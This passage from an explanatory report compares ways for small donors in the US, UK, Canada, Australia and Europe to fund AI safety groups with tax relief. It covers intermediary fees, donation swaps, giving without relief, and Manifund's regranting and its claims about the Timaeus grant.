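The funder or its intermediary does most of the initial work, and the recipient writes the reports. The procedure lasts until the recipient has spent the money and reported on it. It does not need to be renewed, but another grant requires another agreement and more reports.

The recipient doesn't have to resemble an American charity, so grants made under this procedure can go to groups that would fail an equivalency determination. They can also fund a charitable project run by a company. But CAF America's *Expenditure Responsibility & Equivalency Determination* excludes general support, construction, endowments and, in most cases, money that the recipient will grant to others. PauseAI Global could probably use such a grant to train volunteers, but not to cover its running costs or, most likely, to fund its small grants to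 organisers.

### Which one suits a $5,000 grant

Fidelity Charitable's *CAF America, Focus* lists CAF America's charges for Fidelity Charitable donors as of August 2026. Setting up expenditure responsibility cost $350 for a grant under $7,000 and nothing for a larger one. A new equivalency determination cost $1,000, and a renewal $500. CAF America also charged an administrative fee, which Fidelity Charitable listed in September 2025 as 5% of the first $200,000.

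The table's figures are for a donor in the 24% bracket who gets full marginal relief, with all fees taken out of the $5,000. They exclude the DAF's own yearly fee.

| Route | Fees | Recipient gets | Price of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| American sister organisation that passes on the whole amount | $0 | $5,000 | 0.76 |
| DAF grant through CAF America, recipient already approved | $250 | $4,750 | 0.80 |
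| Single gift through CAF America, without a DAF | $400 | $4,600 | 0.83 |
| DAF grant through CAF America, new recipient, expenditure responsibility | $600 | $4,400 | 0.86 |
| DAF grant through CAF America, new equivalency determination | $1,250 | $3,750 | 1.01 |

For a single $5,000 grant to a new recipient, expenditure responsibility is clearly better, because a new equivalency determination would cost slightly more than the donor's tax saving. CAF America seems to take a similar view. *International donations CAF America*, a help page from the donation software company Change, says that CAF America typically requires only expenditure responsibility for grants under $50,000. It also says that charities registered in Canada or Britain need no extra vetting, which makes them cheaper for Americans to support.

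An equivalency determination may not save a small donor money over expenditure responsibility, even for repeated grants, where it has the better reputation. Suppose a donor gives $5,000 a year for four years. A determination would cost $1,000 plus at least one $500 renewal. Expenditure responsibility would cost $350 if CAF America charged only to set up the relationship, or $1,400 if it charged every year. The 5% fee would add $1,000 to both options.

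The stronger reason to choose a determination for repeated grants is that the recipient can spend the money on whatever it needs most, without keeping a separate fund and writing reports for each grant. A determination is also better when several American funders want to support the same group, because the later funders pay less for it. PauseAI Global is already on file at NGOsource, so a sponsor that uses NGOsource would probably find a determination easier even for one grant.

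If a donor uses expenditure responsibility through Fidelity Charitable, grants below $7,000 incur a $350 charge. A new recipient would get $6,205 from a $6,900 grant but $6,745 from a $7,100 grant. Combining two years' giving into one $10,000 grant would also avoid the charge.

### Canada

Canadian donors get a tax credit for gifts to registered Canadian charities. In Ontario, a C$5,000 gift saves most donors nearly C$2,000 in 2026, so each dollar given costs them about 61 cents. A direct gift to a foreign charity normally earns no credit, but the tax treaty with the United States lets people with American income claim gifts to American charities against that income, within limits. Canada also registers some foreign universities, so a gift to an AI safety group at one of them can qualify.

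Many Canadians used to give to MIRI through Rethink Charity (a separate organisation from the fiscal sponsor Rethink Priorities), but MIRI reports that this channel has been paused since July 2023. For a donor in Ontario, the pause raises the after-tax cost of giving MIRI $1 from about $0.61, before any fee, to $1.

RC Forward itself, a project of Rethink Charity Foundation, is still open. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Tax Deductibility by Country* still directs Canadians to it for gifts to several foreign animal charities. Donors choose a project instead of a charity, so someone who wants to support Wild Animal Initiative selects "Improve understanding of wild animal welfare through innovative field research". The project names probably reflect Canadian law, under which the Canadian charity is expected to pay for work that serves its own purposes. An AI safety donor could ask RC Forward whether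 it has, or would consider, a similar project.

Until June 2022, a Canadian charity could fund a research group without Canadian charitable status only if the charity directed the research. The charity can now make a grant and let the group run its own project, as long as the grant furthers the charity's purpose and the charity keeps documents that prove it. The procedure is similar to American expenditure responsibility, and it gives Canadian charities a practical way to fund MIRI, PauseAI Global or an unregistered team in Montreal.

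The new rules help charities more than donors, because directed gifts are still banned and a charity that accepts one can lose its registration. A charity with its own AI safety programme could choose to make a grant to MIRI, but a donor can't give the charity C$5,000 on the understanding that it will pass the money to MIRI.

A Canadian DAF may help, because the donor gives first and recommends a grant later. PauseAI suggests Charitable Impact, a Canadian DAF provider. The donor should describe the intended recipient to the provider and ask about fees and minimum grants before contributing, because the donor can't get the money back afterwards. A provider that makes grants only to registered Canadian charities wouldn't work for a gift abroad.

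### Australia

Australians can deduct gifts of A$2 or more to an organisation with deductible gift recipient (DGR) status. In 2026–27, someone with a taxable income of A$100,000 saves 30% of the gift in income tax and 2% in Medicare levy, so an A$1,000 gift costs them A$680. A registered charity qualifies for DGR status only if it fits one of several dozen categories or Parliament has listed it by name.

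None of the categories is for reducing risks from new technology, and AI safety groups fit the existing ones poorly:

- **Public benevolent institutions** relieve poverty, sickness, disability or similar distress. Their work has to help people who are already in need, not prevent a possible future disaster.
- **Harm prevention charities** work on a fixed list of harms, such as self-harm, substance abuse and gambling.
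- **Approved research institutes** do scientific research. A technical AI safety lab might qualify with separate approval, but a policy or campaign group would struggle.

The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government, recommended in 2024 that most kinds of charity should be able to get DGR status. The change would probably help AI safety charities a lot.

Tax-deductible gifts to foreign groups are even harder to make. DGRs generally have to be in Australia, and the main DGR category for work abroad covers aid to developing countries. A DAF doesn't solve the problem, because Australian DAFs usually operate inside public ancillary funds, which can make grants only to organisations with DGR status.

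PauseAI tells Australians who want a deduction to give through a DGR-endorsed charity, but doesn't name one that would support its work. It is unclear whether any specialist AI safety group in Australia currently has DGR status. Donors can check whether a group has the status, and from what date, on ABN Lookup, the government's free business register.

An Australian public university is the most dependable choice, because these universities have DGR status and some employ AI safety researchers. The donor can ask the university to use the gift for AI safety research, but the university has to choose which researchers receive it. Australians who would rather support a group abroad can give without a deduction or look for someone to swap donations with.

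## Donation swaps and gifts without tax relief

A donor with no affordable intermediary can swap donations with someone abroad, each giving to the other's chosen group, or can give directly and forgo the tax relief. A swap can keep much of the relief, but no tax authority seems to have ruled on whether donors in a swap are entitled to it.

### A swap between France and the United States

In the winter of 2024–25, the French donor who couldn't get relief on a gift to Lightcone arranged a swap with an American. The French donor would give €1,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for mosquito nets and qualifies for tax relief in many countries, including France. In return, the American would give Lightcone $810 that would otherwise have gone to GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that recommends AMF.

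The table compares the swap with the French donor sending $810 directly to Lightcone, at about $1.04 to the euro.

| | No swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone receives | $810 | $810 |
| GiveWell or AMF receives | $810 | $1,040 (€1,000) |
| French donor pays, after tax | €779 | €340 |
| American pays, before any tax relief | $810 | $810 |

The whole gain comes from the French tax reduction of €660. The French donor keeps €439 of it, and the other €221 goes to the American's preferred cause. Each euro that Lightcone receives costs the French donor €0.44. The American's tax doesn't change, because Lightcone and GiveWell are both American charities.

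A public message later confirmed the $810 gift. There seems to be no public confirmation of the €1,000 gift, so it isn't clear who paid first.

A British donor can do better than an equal swap, because Gift Aid turns a £1,000 donation to AMF into £1,250. An American who wants to support AMF could reasonably give Lightcone the equivalent of £1,250 in return. Giving the same £1,000 through the Anglo-American Charity would get Lightcone only £1,000 at the charity's early 2025 fees.

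Only one donor in a swap needs to get tax relief. An American who takes the standard deduction and has already used the $1,000 allowance for cash gifts loses no tax relief by giving to a foreign campaign group or an unregistered project. Their partner abroad can then claim relief by giving to a recognised charity in their own country.

### The effective altruism swap system

Effective altruists were trading donations informally before anyone built a system for it. *Can we set up a system for international donation trading* proposed a marketplace and provided a public spreadsheet to start one. In 2018, volunteers in Christchurch, New Zealand, launched a website that matched donors automatically. Donors entered the smallest and largest amounts they would swap and an expiry date for the offer.

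The site covered Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States, South Africa and ten European countries. *Announcing the EA donation swap system* (Low, Spoor and colleagues, 2018) estimated how much tax relief donors were missing. Survey respondents gave about $2 million in 2017, excluding very large donors and six countries that already had many recognised charities. If half of that earned no relief and the average rate of relief was 40%, donors missed out on $400,000.

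The site never attracted many users, and the organisers eventually closed it for that reason. In *Moral trades for tax deductibility*, OscarD (2022) was looking for a swap partner for A$50,000, with about A$15,000 of tax at stake and eight days left in the Australian tax year. The volunteer then running the site replied that it usually had a handful of offers a month and had been broken for some weeks. Arthur D asked about swaps in December 2024 (*Arthur D's quick takes*) and was told that the site had closed seven months earlier.

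The swap system was mainly short of global health donors in countries with many recognised charities. It matched equal amounts, so these donors usually gained nothing from a swap, as a commenter pointed out at the launch. The organisers had considered offering them an incentive but decided to keep the first version simple.

Donors now look for swap partners on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Laughlin (2025), in *Donation swap with me please?*, sought a swap of about A$27,000 in April to benefit an animal welfare fund that isn't deductible in Australia, and soon reported that it seemed to be covered. Grundy (2026), in *Donation swap before June 30?*, sought a swap of about A$6,500 for the same fund four days before the tax year ended.

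AI safety donors have posted similar requests. A Canadian wanted to get about C$7,000 to MIRI, and an American offered $751, the unused part of that year's $1,000 allowance. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey offered to give up to $4,500 from Australia if a partner gave $2,000 to MIRI and $1,000 to Lightcone. With tax relief of about a third, giving $4,500 would cost Bailey about $3,000, the same as giving directly without relief, so the whole gain would go to the partner's charity. This gives a global health donor a good reason to take part.

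### Partners, amounts and timing

A donor's swap partner might not pay. An escrow agent, who would normally hold both sides' money until each had paid, doesn't help because each donor has to make their own gift to get tax relief. In the discussion of the spreadsheet, people suggested that donors send their agreement to a trusted third person before paying, or pay in instalments of $1,000 and exchange receipts after each one. Paying in instalments limits how much a donor can lose but takes more work.

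It makes sense for the donor who would mind a default less to pay first. If the French donor had paid first and the American had then defaulted, the French donor would still have bought €1,000 of mosquito nets for €340 after tax.

A swap can also fail when both sides pay. One commenter on the launch post described two donors:

- Donor A has no preference between Rethink Priorities and AMF, but gets tax relief only for Rethink Priorities, so would give it $2,000 anyway.
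- Donor B cares far more about Rethink Priorities but gets relief only for AMF. Without a swap, B would give Rethink Priorities $850 and forgo the relief.

Without a swap, Rethink Priorities receives $2,850. If the donors swap $1,000, it receives only $2,000, all of it from A, and AMF gets the other $1,000. B thinks the swap has worked, but it has cost B's favourite charity $850. Donors can avoid this by asking where their partner's money would go without the swap. In the French case, the American volunteered that the money would otherwise go to GiveWell.

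Exchange rates are a smaller problem. The French donor and the American each promised a fixed amount in their own currency, so neither had to pay more if the rate moved. A 2% movement would have changed the value of the $810 by about €16. Swaps also avoid international bank transfer fees.

### Whether a swapped gift is still a gift

Donation swaps may not qualify for tax relief, because relief is for gifts and each donor in a swap pays partly because they expect the other to do something in return. Low and colleagues said that some effective altruists with legal experience thought swaps were acceptable in their own countries, but that the team hadn't confirmed this everywhere. When a commenter asked for details, one of the organisers said the advice was unofficial and gave three arguments for it: the donor receives nothing from the charity, the partner has no legal duty to pay, and relief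 doesn't depend on why the donor chose the charity.

The first two arguments are weak under current American rules. The IRS's *Charitable, etc., contributions and gifts; allowance of deduction* (2021), a Treasury regulation, requires donors to subtract the value of any goods or services, including "benefits", that they expect in return, whether from the charity or "any other party". This wording applies to gifts made since 17 December 2019, after the swap system launched. The notice that introduced it (Federal Register, 2020) explicitly mentions benefits from third parties. An expectation is enough, so the partner's legal freedom to back out doesn't settle the matter.

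It is unclear whether a partner's gift to a charity gives the donor a benefit with a market value. If it does, the American who gave $810 in return for a €1,000 gift to AMF could deduct nothing. But the American received no money, goods or services, and the regulation's examples are things like museum-style memberships, auction purchases and state tax credits.

*Should All Your Friends/Family Repay You With Donations?* proposed that friends who owe a donor money should repay it by giving to charity. A commenter objected that a friend would have to reduce their deduction by the value of any personal benefit, even one from a third party. That seems right, because the friend gets out of a debt. A swap partner only gets to see a favourite charity funded, which is much harder to price.

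British rules raise the same question. *Gift Aid donor benefits*, from the Charity Tax Group, which represents UK charities on tax, defines a benefit as an item or service that the charity or a third party provides to the donor, or to someone connected to them, in consequence of the gift. In a swap, the partner's money goes to a charity rather than to the donor, which probably helps the donor's case. But according to the group's *Review of HMRC’s Guidance on Gift Aid Donor Benefits*, HMRC's exception for benefits from unconnected third parties covers only those that nobody asked for. Donors in a swap do ask for the partner's gift. The group's *HMRC updates Gift Aid Donor Benefits guidance* criticises the "in consequence" test for leaving too much uncertain.

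Australians, who post many of the requests, face the least encouraging wording. The Australian Taxation Office's guidance *Gift types and conditions*, updated in July 2026, says that the donor "does not expect anything in return" and does not materially benefit. A swap arguably meets the second condition, but it fails a literal reading of the first.

None of these documents mentions donation swaps, and a donor with A$27,000 at stake should ask a tax adviser. A written contract would protect against a partner who doesn't pay, but it would make the two gifts look more like a trade. American donors should avoid making their gift conditional on the partner's payment, since the IRS generally allows no deduction for a gift that takes effect only if something else happens. If France had refused the tax reduction in the Lightcone case, the French donor would have paid €1,000 to get Lightcone the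 same amount as a direct gift of €779.

Many countries cap what one person can give to a political candidate or bar foreigners from giving at all. Paying through someone else to avoid these rules, as in a donation swap, can be a crime, even if the candidate promises to regulate AI. A commenter on *What is the best way to do donation swapping* calls swaps between donors to capped political campaigns "extremely illegal".

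### Giving without relief

The simplest option is to send the money and forgo the relief. If a donor is willing to spend C after tax, a recognised charity would receive C/(1 − t), where t is the rate of relief, and an unrecognised group would receive C. The unrecognised group is therefore the better choice only if each unit of money does at least 1/(1 − t) times as much good there as at the charity.

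The last column adds the cost of sending $1,000 abroad. This comes to 5.5%, based on the 3% currency exchange loss and $25 bank fee assumed in EA Funds' *Donating effectively does not necessarily imply donating tax‑deductibly* (2020).

| Donor | t | Break-even | Break-even with transfer costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, standard deduction, allowance already used | 0 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| United States, 24% bracket, full marginal relief | 0.24 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
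| Australia, income of A$100,000 | 0.32 | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| United Kingdom, higher rate | 0.40 | 1.67 | 1.76 |
| France, 66% reduction | 0.66 | 2.94 | 3.11 |

EA Funds, a platform for donating to funds and charities in effective altruism, argues that many donors care too much about tax relief. In its example, a donor with a 25% tax rate can give $100 to a domestic charity at a net cost of $75, or give $75 to a foreign charity that does twice as much good per dollar. The foreign gift does 50% more good for the same cost. EA Funds suggests giving up relief whenever the other recipient is at least twice as good. That threshold is cautious for most donors but too low for French donors, for whom the other recipient must be nearly three times as good to make up for the lost relief.

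The argument depends on how much charities differ in effectiveness. EA Funds says typical donors believe the best charities are about 1.5 times as good as others, but that the real figure is closer to 5 to 100 times. If so, no rate in the table should stop a donor from choosing the better charity.

That range is hard to apply to AI safety. In global health, researchers can count malaria deaths and estimate what it costs to prevent one. Nobody can observe how much a research group or a campaign has reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe, and well-informed donors disagree about whether some of this work helps at all. The range also compares the best charity with an average one. A donor choosing between Lightcone and a French AI safety group already thinks both are good, so the ratio is probably much smaller.

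EA Funds accepts that relative impact is hard to know, but replies that a donor only has to believe the ratio is large enough. That is reasonable, since uncertainty alone is no reason to prefer the deductible charity. If a donor thinks a foreign group is equally likely to be five times or half as good per euro as a domestic one, the average is 2.75, which is enough for the British donor but not quite for the French one. But the five is a guess, and donors tend to be too optimistic about a group that has just impressed them.

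The French donor at first reached the opposite conclusion from EA Funds and planned to support French AI safety groups unless Lightcone became deductible. With the swap, each euro Lightcone received cost the donor €0.44, so Lightcone had to be only about 1.3 times as good as a French group to be the better choice, instead of 2.9 times.

The case for forgoing tax relief is strongest when the deductible options all support a different cause. An Australian who thinks AI safety is far more important than global health might not find a ratio of 1.5 demanding. The case is weakest for a French donor choosing between two similar research groups.

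Some donors treat deductibility as a sign that an organisation is legitimate. If a gift isn't deductible, they should check who controls the money and whether the group publishes accounts. In some countries, a large gift to an unrecognised group can lead to gift tax. Donors who have taken Giving What We Can's pledge to give a share of their income can calculate that share from income after tax if they don't expect tax relief on their gifts.

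## What small donors can and cannot fund through these channels

A donor can fund anyone without tax relief, but the recipients they can fund with relief depend on where they pay tax and how much they give. The table below covers seven AI safety recipients and five donor countries, which makes 35 combinations. A gift of 500 in the donor's currency can qualify for relief in 12 of them, and a gift of 50,000 can qualify in up to 20.

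### Seven recipients and five countries

The table shows the position in December 2026, based on the donation pages of MIRI, CLR, Forethought and PauseAI and on the intermediaries' terms. The British minimums in those terms date from early 2025. "Direct" means a gift to the recipient, or to its American fiscal sponsor, is deductible. "None known" means no tested route seems to exist, though someone might still create one.

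| Recipient | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Netherlands | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Direct | Intermediary, from £1,000 | Intermediary, above €20,000 | Direct | None known |
| Lightcone | Direct | Intermediary, from £1,000 | None known | None known | None known |
| Forethought | Intermediary, no stated minimum | Intermediary, no stated minimum | On request, above $20,000 | Intermediary, no stated minimum | On request, above $20,000 |
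| CLR | Intermediary, no stated minimum | Intermediary, no stated minimum | Intermediary, above €20,000 | Intermediary, no stated minimum | None known |
| PauseAI Global | Sister charity, no stated minimum | Intermediary, from £10,000 | None known | Direct | None known |
| Project at Ashgro | Direct | Intermediary, from £1,000 | None known | None known | None known |
| Individual researcher | Not deductible | Not deductible | Not deductible | Not deductible | Not deductible |

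Of the 12 combinations available for a gift of 500, six are for American donors, four for Dutch donors and two for British donors. At 5,000, three more become available, all for British donors. French donors have the most generous tax relief of the five groups, but they can claim it for almost none of these recipients.

Even a direct route doesn't guarantee tax relief, because the American and Dutch limits on small gifts still apply. Forethought offers only to look into tax relief in Germany or France.

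The German column could change quickly. If MIRI or Lightcone completed the Maecenata Foundation's paperwork, a German donor could give either of them €500 and deduct it. PauseAI would have a harder time, in Britain as well as Germany, because it is a campaign group.

### How fixed fees close routes to small gifts

An intermediary has to check a foreign recipient whether the donor gives £500 or £50,000. It can cover the cost with a fixed fee or refuse small gifts altogether. The effect of a fee is easy to calculate:

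share of relief left = 1 − F / R

If an intermediary charges a fixed fee, the fee uses up a larger share of the tax relief as the gift gets smaller. Once the fee exceeds the relief, the donor would do better to send the money directly.

The table applies this to gifts of three sizes. For comparison, the first row shows a gift to global health charities through GiveWell UK. According to GiveWell, CAF charges GiveWell UK 4% of one-off gifts, including Gift Aid. The British donors pay tax at 40%, the Americans at 24% with full marginal relief, and the Germans at 42%. All have enough income to use the relief in full.

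| Route | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK donor to global health charities, through GiveWell UK | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| UK donor to an American nonprofit, through the Anglo-American Charity | Below the minimum | 90% | 93% |
| American in Britain, through CAF American Donor Fund (British relief only) | −60% | 84% | 90% |
| US donor to an approved foreign charity, through CAF America | 33% | 67% | 67% |
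| US donor to a new foreign charity, through CAF America | −233% | 67% | 67% |
| German donor to a vetted foreign charity, through Maecenata | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| German donor to MIRI, through Effektiv Spenden | Below the minimum | Below the minimum | 100%, before any fee |

A British donor giving £5,000 keeps the same share of the tax relief whether the gift goes to Lightcone or to a malaria charity, but at £500 only the malaria charity is available. The worst case for an American is a $500 gift to a foreign charity that CAF America hasn't approved, because the $400 fee uses up the $120 tax saving and another $280 of the gift.

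Maecenata's row shows that the problem comes more from how intermediaries charge than from foreign giving itself. A percentage fee with no minimum takes the same share of every donation, although the recipient then bears much of the cost of the initial check.

Recipients adapt to these fees by using a larger body's approval. The Church of England's Diocese in Europe (2025) advises Americans who want to support a local chaplaincy to give to the diocese and name the chaplaincy. The diocese already qualifies with CAF America, while a chaplaincy that received the gift directly could face a $400 vetting fee. Even then, the diocese recommends CAF America for gifts of around $1,000, not for smaller regular ones. New AI safety projects do something similar when they join a fiscal sponsor.

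### Do donors follow the relief?

These rules clearly limit what small donors can fund with tax relief. They may also steer donors towards established charities in a few countries and towards pooled funds, but there is much less evidence for that.

The options favour established charities, but a charity's age matters less than whether it has a recognised legal home where the donor pays tax. GiveWell lists local services through which people in Estonia, France and Germany can support charities it recommends. A French donor can give directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, but has no comparable route to any AI safety group in the first table. However, Dutch donors can deduct gifts to PauseAI's Dutch foundation, which is less than three years old. Americans can deduct gifts to a project that joined Ashgro last month, just as they can deduct gifts to MIRI.

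Donors' accounts differ on whether tax relief affects which charities they support. Relief might have changed the French donor's choice between Lightcone and French groups. Bailey, the Australian who sought a swap, expected to support MIRI and Lightcone even if nobody agreed to one, and planned to spend the same amount after tax either way, so relief mainly changed how much the charities would receive.

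Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the amount charities receive for each 1% change in the price of giving. Bailey's plan implies an elasticity of −1. *Are Tax Incentives for Charitable Giving Efficient?* (Fack and Landais, 2010) found a weaker response to increases in the French tax reduction, roughly −0.2 to −0.6. *More giving or more givers?* (Almunia, Guceri and colleagues, 2020) estimated about −0.3 from British tax returns. Older American studies often found responses of −1 or stronger.

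For a British higher-rate taxpayer, losing all relief raises the cost of getting £1 to a charity from 60p to £1. The charity would then receive about 14% less if the price elasticity of giving is −0.3, and 40% less if it is −1.

These studies probably understate the effect on a group like Lightcone, because they measure how total giving changes when giving to all recognised charities becomes cheaper or more expensive. A British donor choosing between Lightcone and Forethought faces different prices for two similar recipients, and can switch without giving less. But someone who reads LessWrong every day may not see another charity as a substitute.

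Changes in AI safety donors' access to tax relief have created natural experiments, but nobody seems to have published the results. CLR's small German donors lost their free service after 2020, and Canadians lost their route to MIRI in 2023. Comparing the number and size of gifts before and after each change would show how much tax relief matters to these donors, although other things about the charities changed too.

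It is also hard to say that donors use pooled funds because of tax. *Donation guide* (2025) advises AI safety donors with up to $1,000 and less than an hour to spare to give to a fund or enter a donor lottery, in which a randomly chosen entrant directs everyone's money. Its reasons, grantmakers' experience and donors' limited time, would still apply if every gift were deductible.

### How pooled money reaches individuals

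Pooled funds can get a deductible gift to an individual, because the fund chooses the recipient instead of the donor.

Suppose an American in the 24% bracket takes the standard deduction and gives $500 in cash to Manifund's regranting programme. If the donor hasn't used up the $1,000 allowance, the gift saves $120 in tax. After Manifund takes 5%, each dollar left for grants costs the donor $0.80, compared with $1 for a personal gift to a researcher. This doesn't count any income tax the researcher owes on the grant.

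By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The grants totaled $5.1 million, an average of about $15,400 each. About half of the 146 grants in the latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, were for around $5,000 or less. Regrantors paid $502 towards a trip from China to a conference and $900 for a student to present interpretability work. One gave $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research.

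Most of the money regrantors gave away in the same cycle did not go to newcomers. Eight other projects received about $1.1 million of the $2.0 million total. Forethought and Lightcone together received $500,000, and American donors can already support both without a regrantor. So a donor who mainly wants to fund newcomers should check a regrantor's past grants before giving.

Manifund (2025) argues that regrantors act quickly and find people larger funders miss. They can offer money without waiting for an application, and the recipient can have it within a week. Manifund prefers grants to people a regrantor knows personally, reasoning that large funders probably already know about an organisation that has raised $1 million.

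Manifund mainly offers this service to people who give at least $50,000 a year. These donors can fund the whole programme, add to one regrantor's budget or nominate a new regrantor. Small donors can also give to a regrantor, but they are unlikely to have much say in who gets a budget.

Small grants also make up a tiny share of the field's funding. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Manifund gave away $6 million in 2025 across all its programmes, while Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, gave about $400 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, another pooled fund, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, but it was in transition in 2026 and its grants could be late. Manifund has also started to handle payments for other people's small-grant programmes, according to *Find funding fast*.

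Donors who want tax relief still face fixed fees when they give to a pooled fund in another country. A British donor seeking relief on £500 has the same problem giving to Manifund as to Lightcone. German donors can at least give small sums to the long-term future fund at Effektiv Spenden.

### The Timaeus grant

Manifund's strongest evidence for regranting is a grant from August 2023, when four regrantors gave $143,000 to Jesse Hoogland's team for a six-month study of how structure forms inside neural networks during training. The team became Timaeus, a research nonprofit. In June 2026, Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute formed Resolution, which soon announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive calling the grant the funder's biggest yet for technical AI safety.

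Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the 2023 grant like an investment in a start-up:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including Manifund's $143,000.
2. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million.
3. $32 million is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023.
4. At that rate of growth, Manifund's stake would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total.

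The result depends on counting the full $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Counting only the base reduces the stake to about $5.2 million, which no longer exceeds the whole regranting budget.

Start-up investors' percentage of a company also shrinks each time it sells new shares, and Manifund's calculation leaves this out. Timaeus raised more money in 2024 and 2025, before the 2026 grant. If it had sold a fifth of its imaginary shares in each of those three years, the original stake would have shrunk by about half, to $3.9 million.

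The 20% is a guess, though perhaps a cautious one. Four of the seven founders that Resolution names came from Timaeus. Giving Timaeus half the credit would raise the stake to $19 million, while giving it a tenth would cut the stake to $3.8 million. Geoffrey Irving, who leads the research, came from the AI Security Institute and had already led well-known work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Nobody can observe what Coefficient would have given either team on its own.

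A more basic problem is that Timaeus might have been funded without Manifund. In its 2023 Manifund application, the team said it had no other funding yet but had applied to two other funders. One of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave it $455,000 a few months later. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review published by Manifund itself, Richardson (2025) thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway. On that view, the $143,000 let the team start several months earlier and gave it some financial security. Hoogland gives Manifund more credit and is fairly sure that its public support helped the team raise money from others.

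The investment calculation gives Manifund credit for much more than a few months. It also measures how much money researchers attracted, not how much safer their work has made AI. Later funders could use the same method to claim credit for their own grants to Timaeus.

Selection bias is another problem. Manifund (2026) argues that because giving depends on rare hits, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program." It had an AI tool rank its past grants in hindsight and chose most of its examples from the top of that ranking. This matters less if one grant really was worth more than $5.2 million, since that grant would make up for every failure. But if many small funders each make risky early grants, one or two will probably back a future success by luck, and those are the funders who will write about it. An independent review of a random sample of the 201 projects would be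 better evidence of the regrantors' skill.

The list of successes does show what small grants can pay for. In October 2023 a regrantor gave Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research into AI consciousness, so that he could work on it instead of applying for jobs. A dozen ordinary donors could raise that much by giving $600 each. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

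### Giving up the choice

Donors who give to a regrantor or a fund can't veto grants they disagree with. Richardson picked out three regrants, worth $550,000 in total, that seemed a poor fit for the programme. Regrantor Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to a publishing project there. Hendrycks objected to being on the list, and Richardson considered the grant a reasonable use of money, but a donor who wanted to fund that organisation could have given to it directly. Another regrantor gave $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark that Richardson worried might speed up AI development.

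Pooling doesn't guarantee that funders will consider a new project either. One critic of Manifund estimated that about two thirds of the proposals then open on the site had no funding, and suspected that many would never be read by anyone with a budget. Manifund replied that its standard for large grants was similar to other funders', and that the site at least lets applicants see how many proposals go unfunded. Donors can read the same proposals and suggest a gift to one of them, so they still mostly choose where their money goes.

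The donor gives up control, but in return someone checks the recipient. Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, warns that people who raise money for themselves face no formal consequences if they spend it on something else, and that donors may never find out. A signed agreement and a charity that can refuse to pay are therefore more valuable to a donor who has only read a proposal online than to one who knows the researcher well.

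A charity has to check the purpose of a grant as well as the recipient's honesty, so even honest applicants can face obstacles. In 2023 an organiser with a good record at other nonprofits wanted to build a movement for a moratorium on AI development. Manifund liked the proposal but wasn't sure how much political advocacy its 501(c)(3) status allowed it to fund. While it worked this out, the organiser set up a GoFundMe page for individual donors. Manifund later found a way to support this kind of work, acting as a fiscal sponsor for PauseAI, but the first donors got no tax relief.
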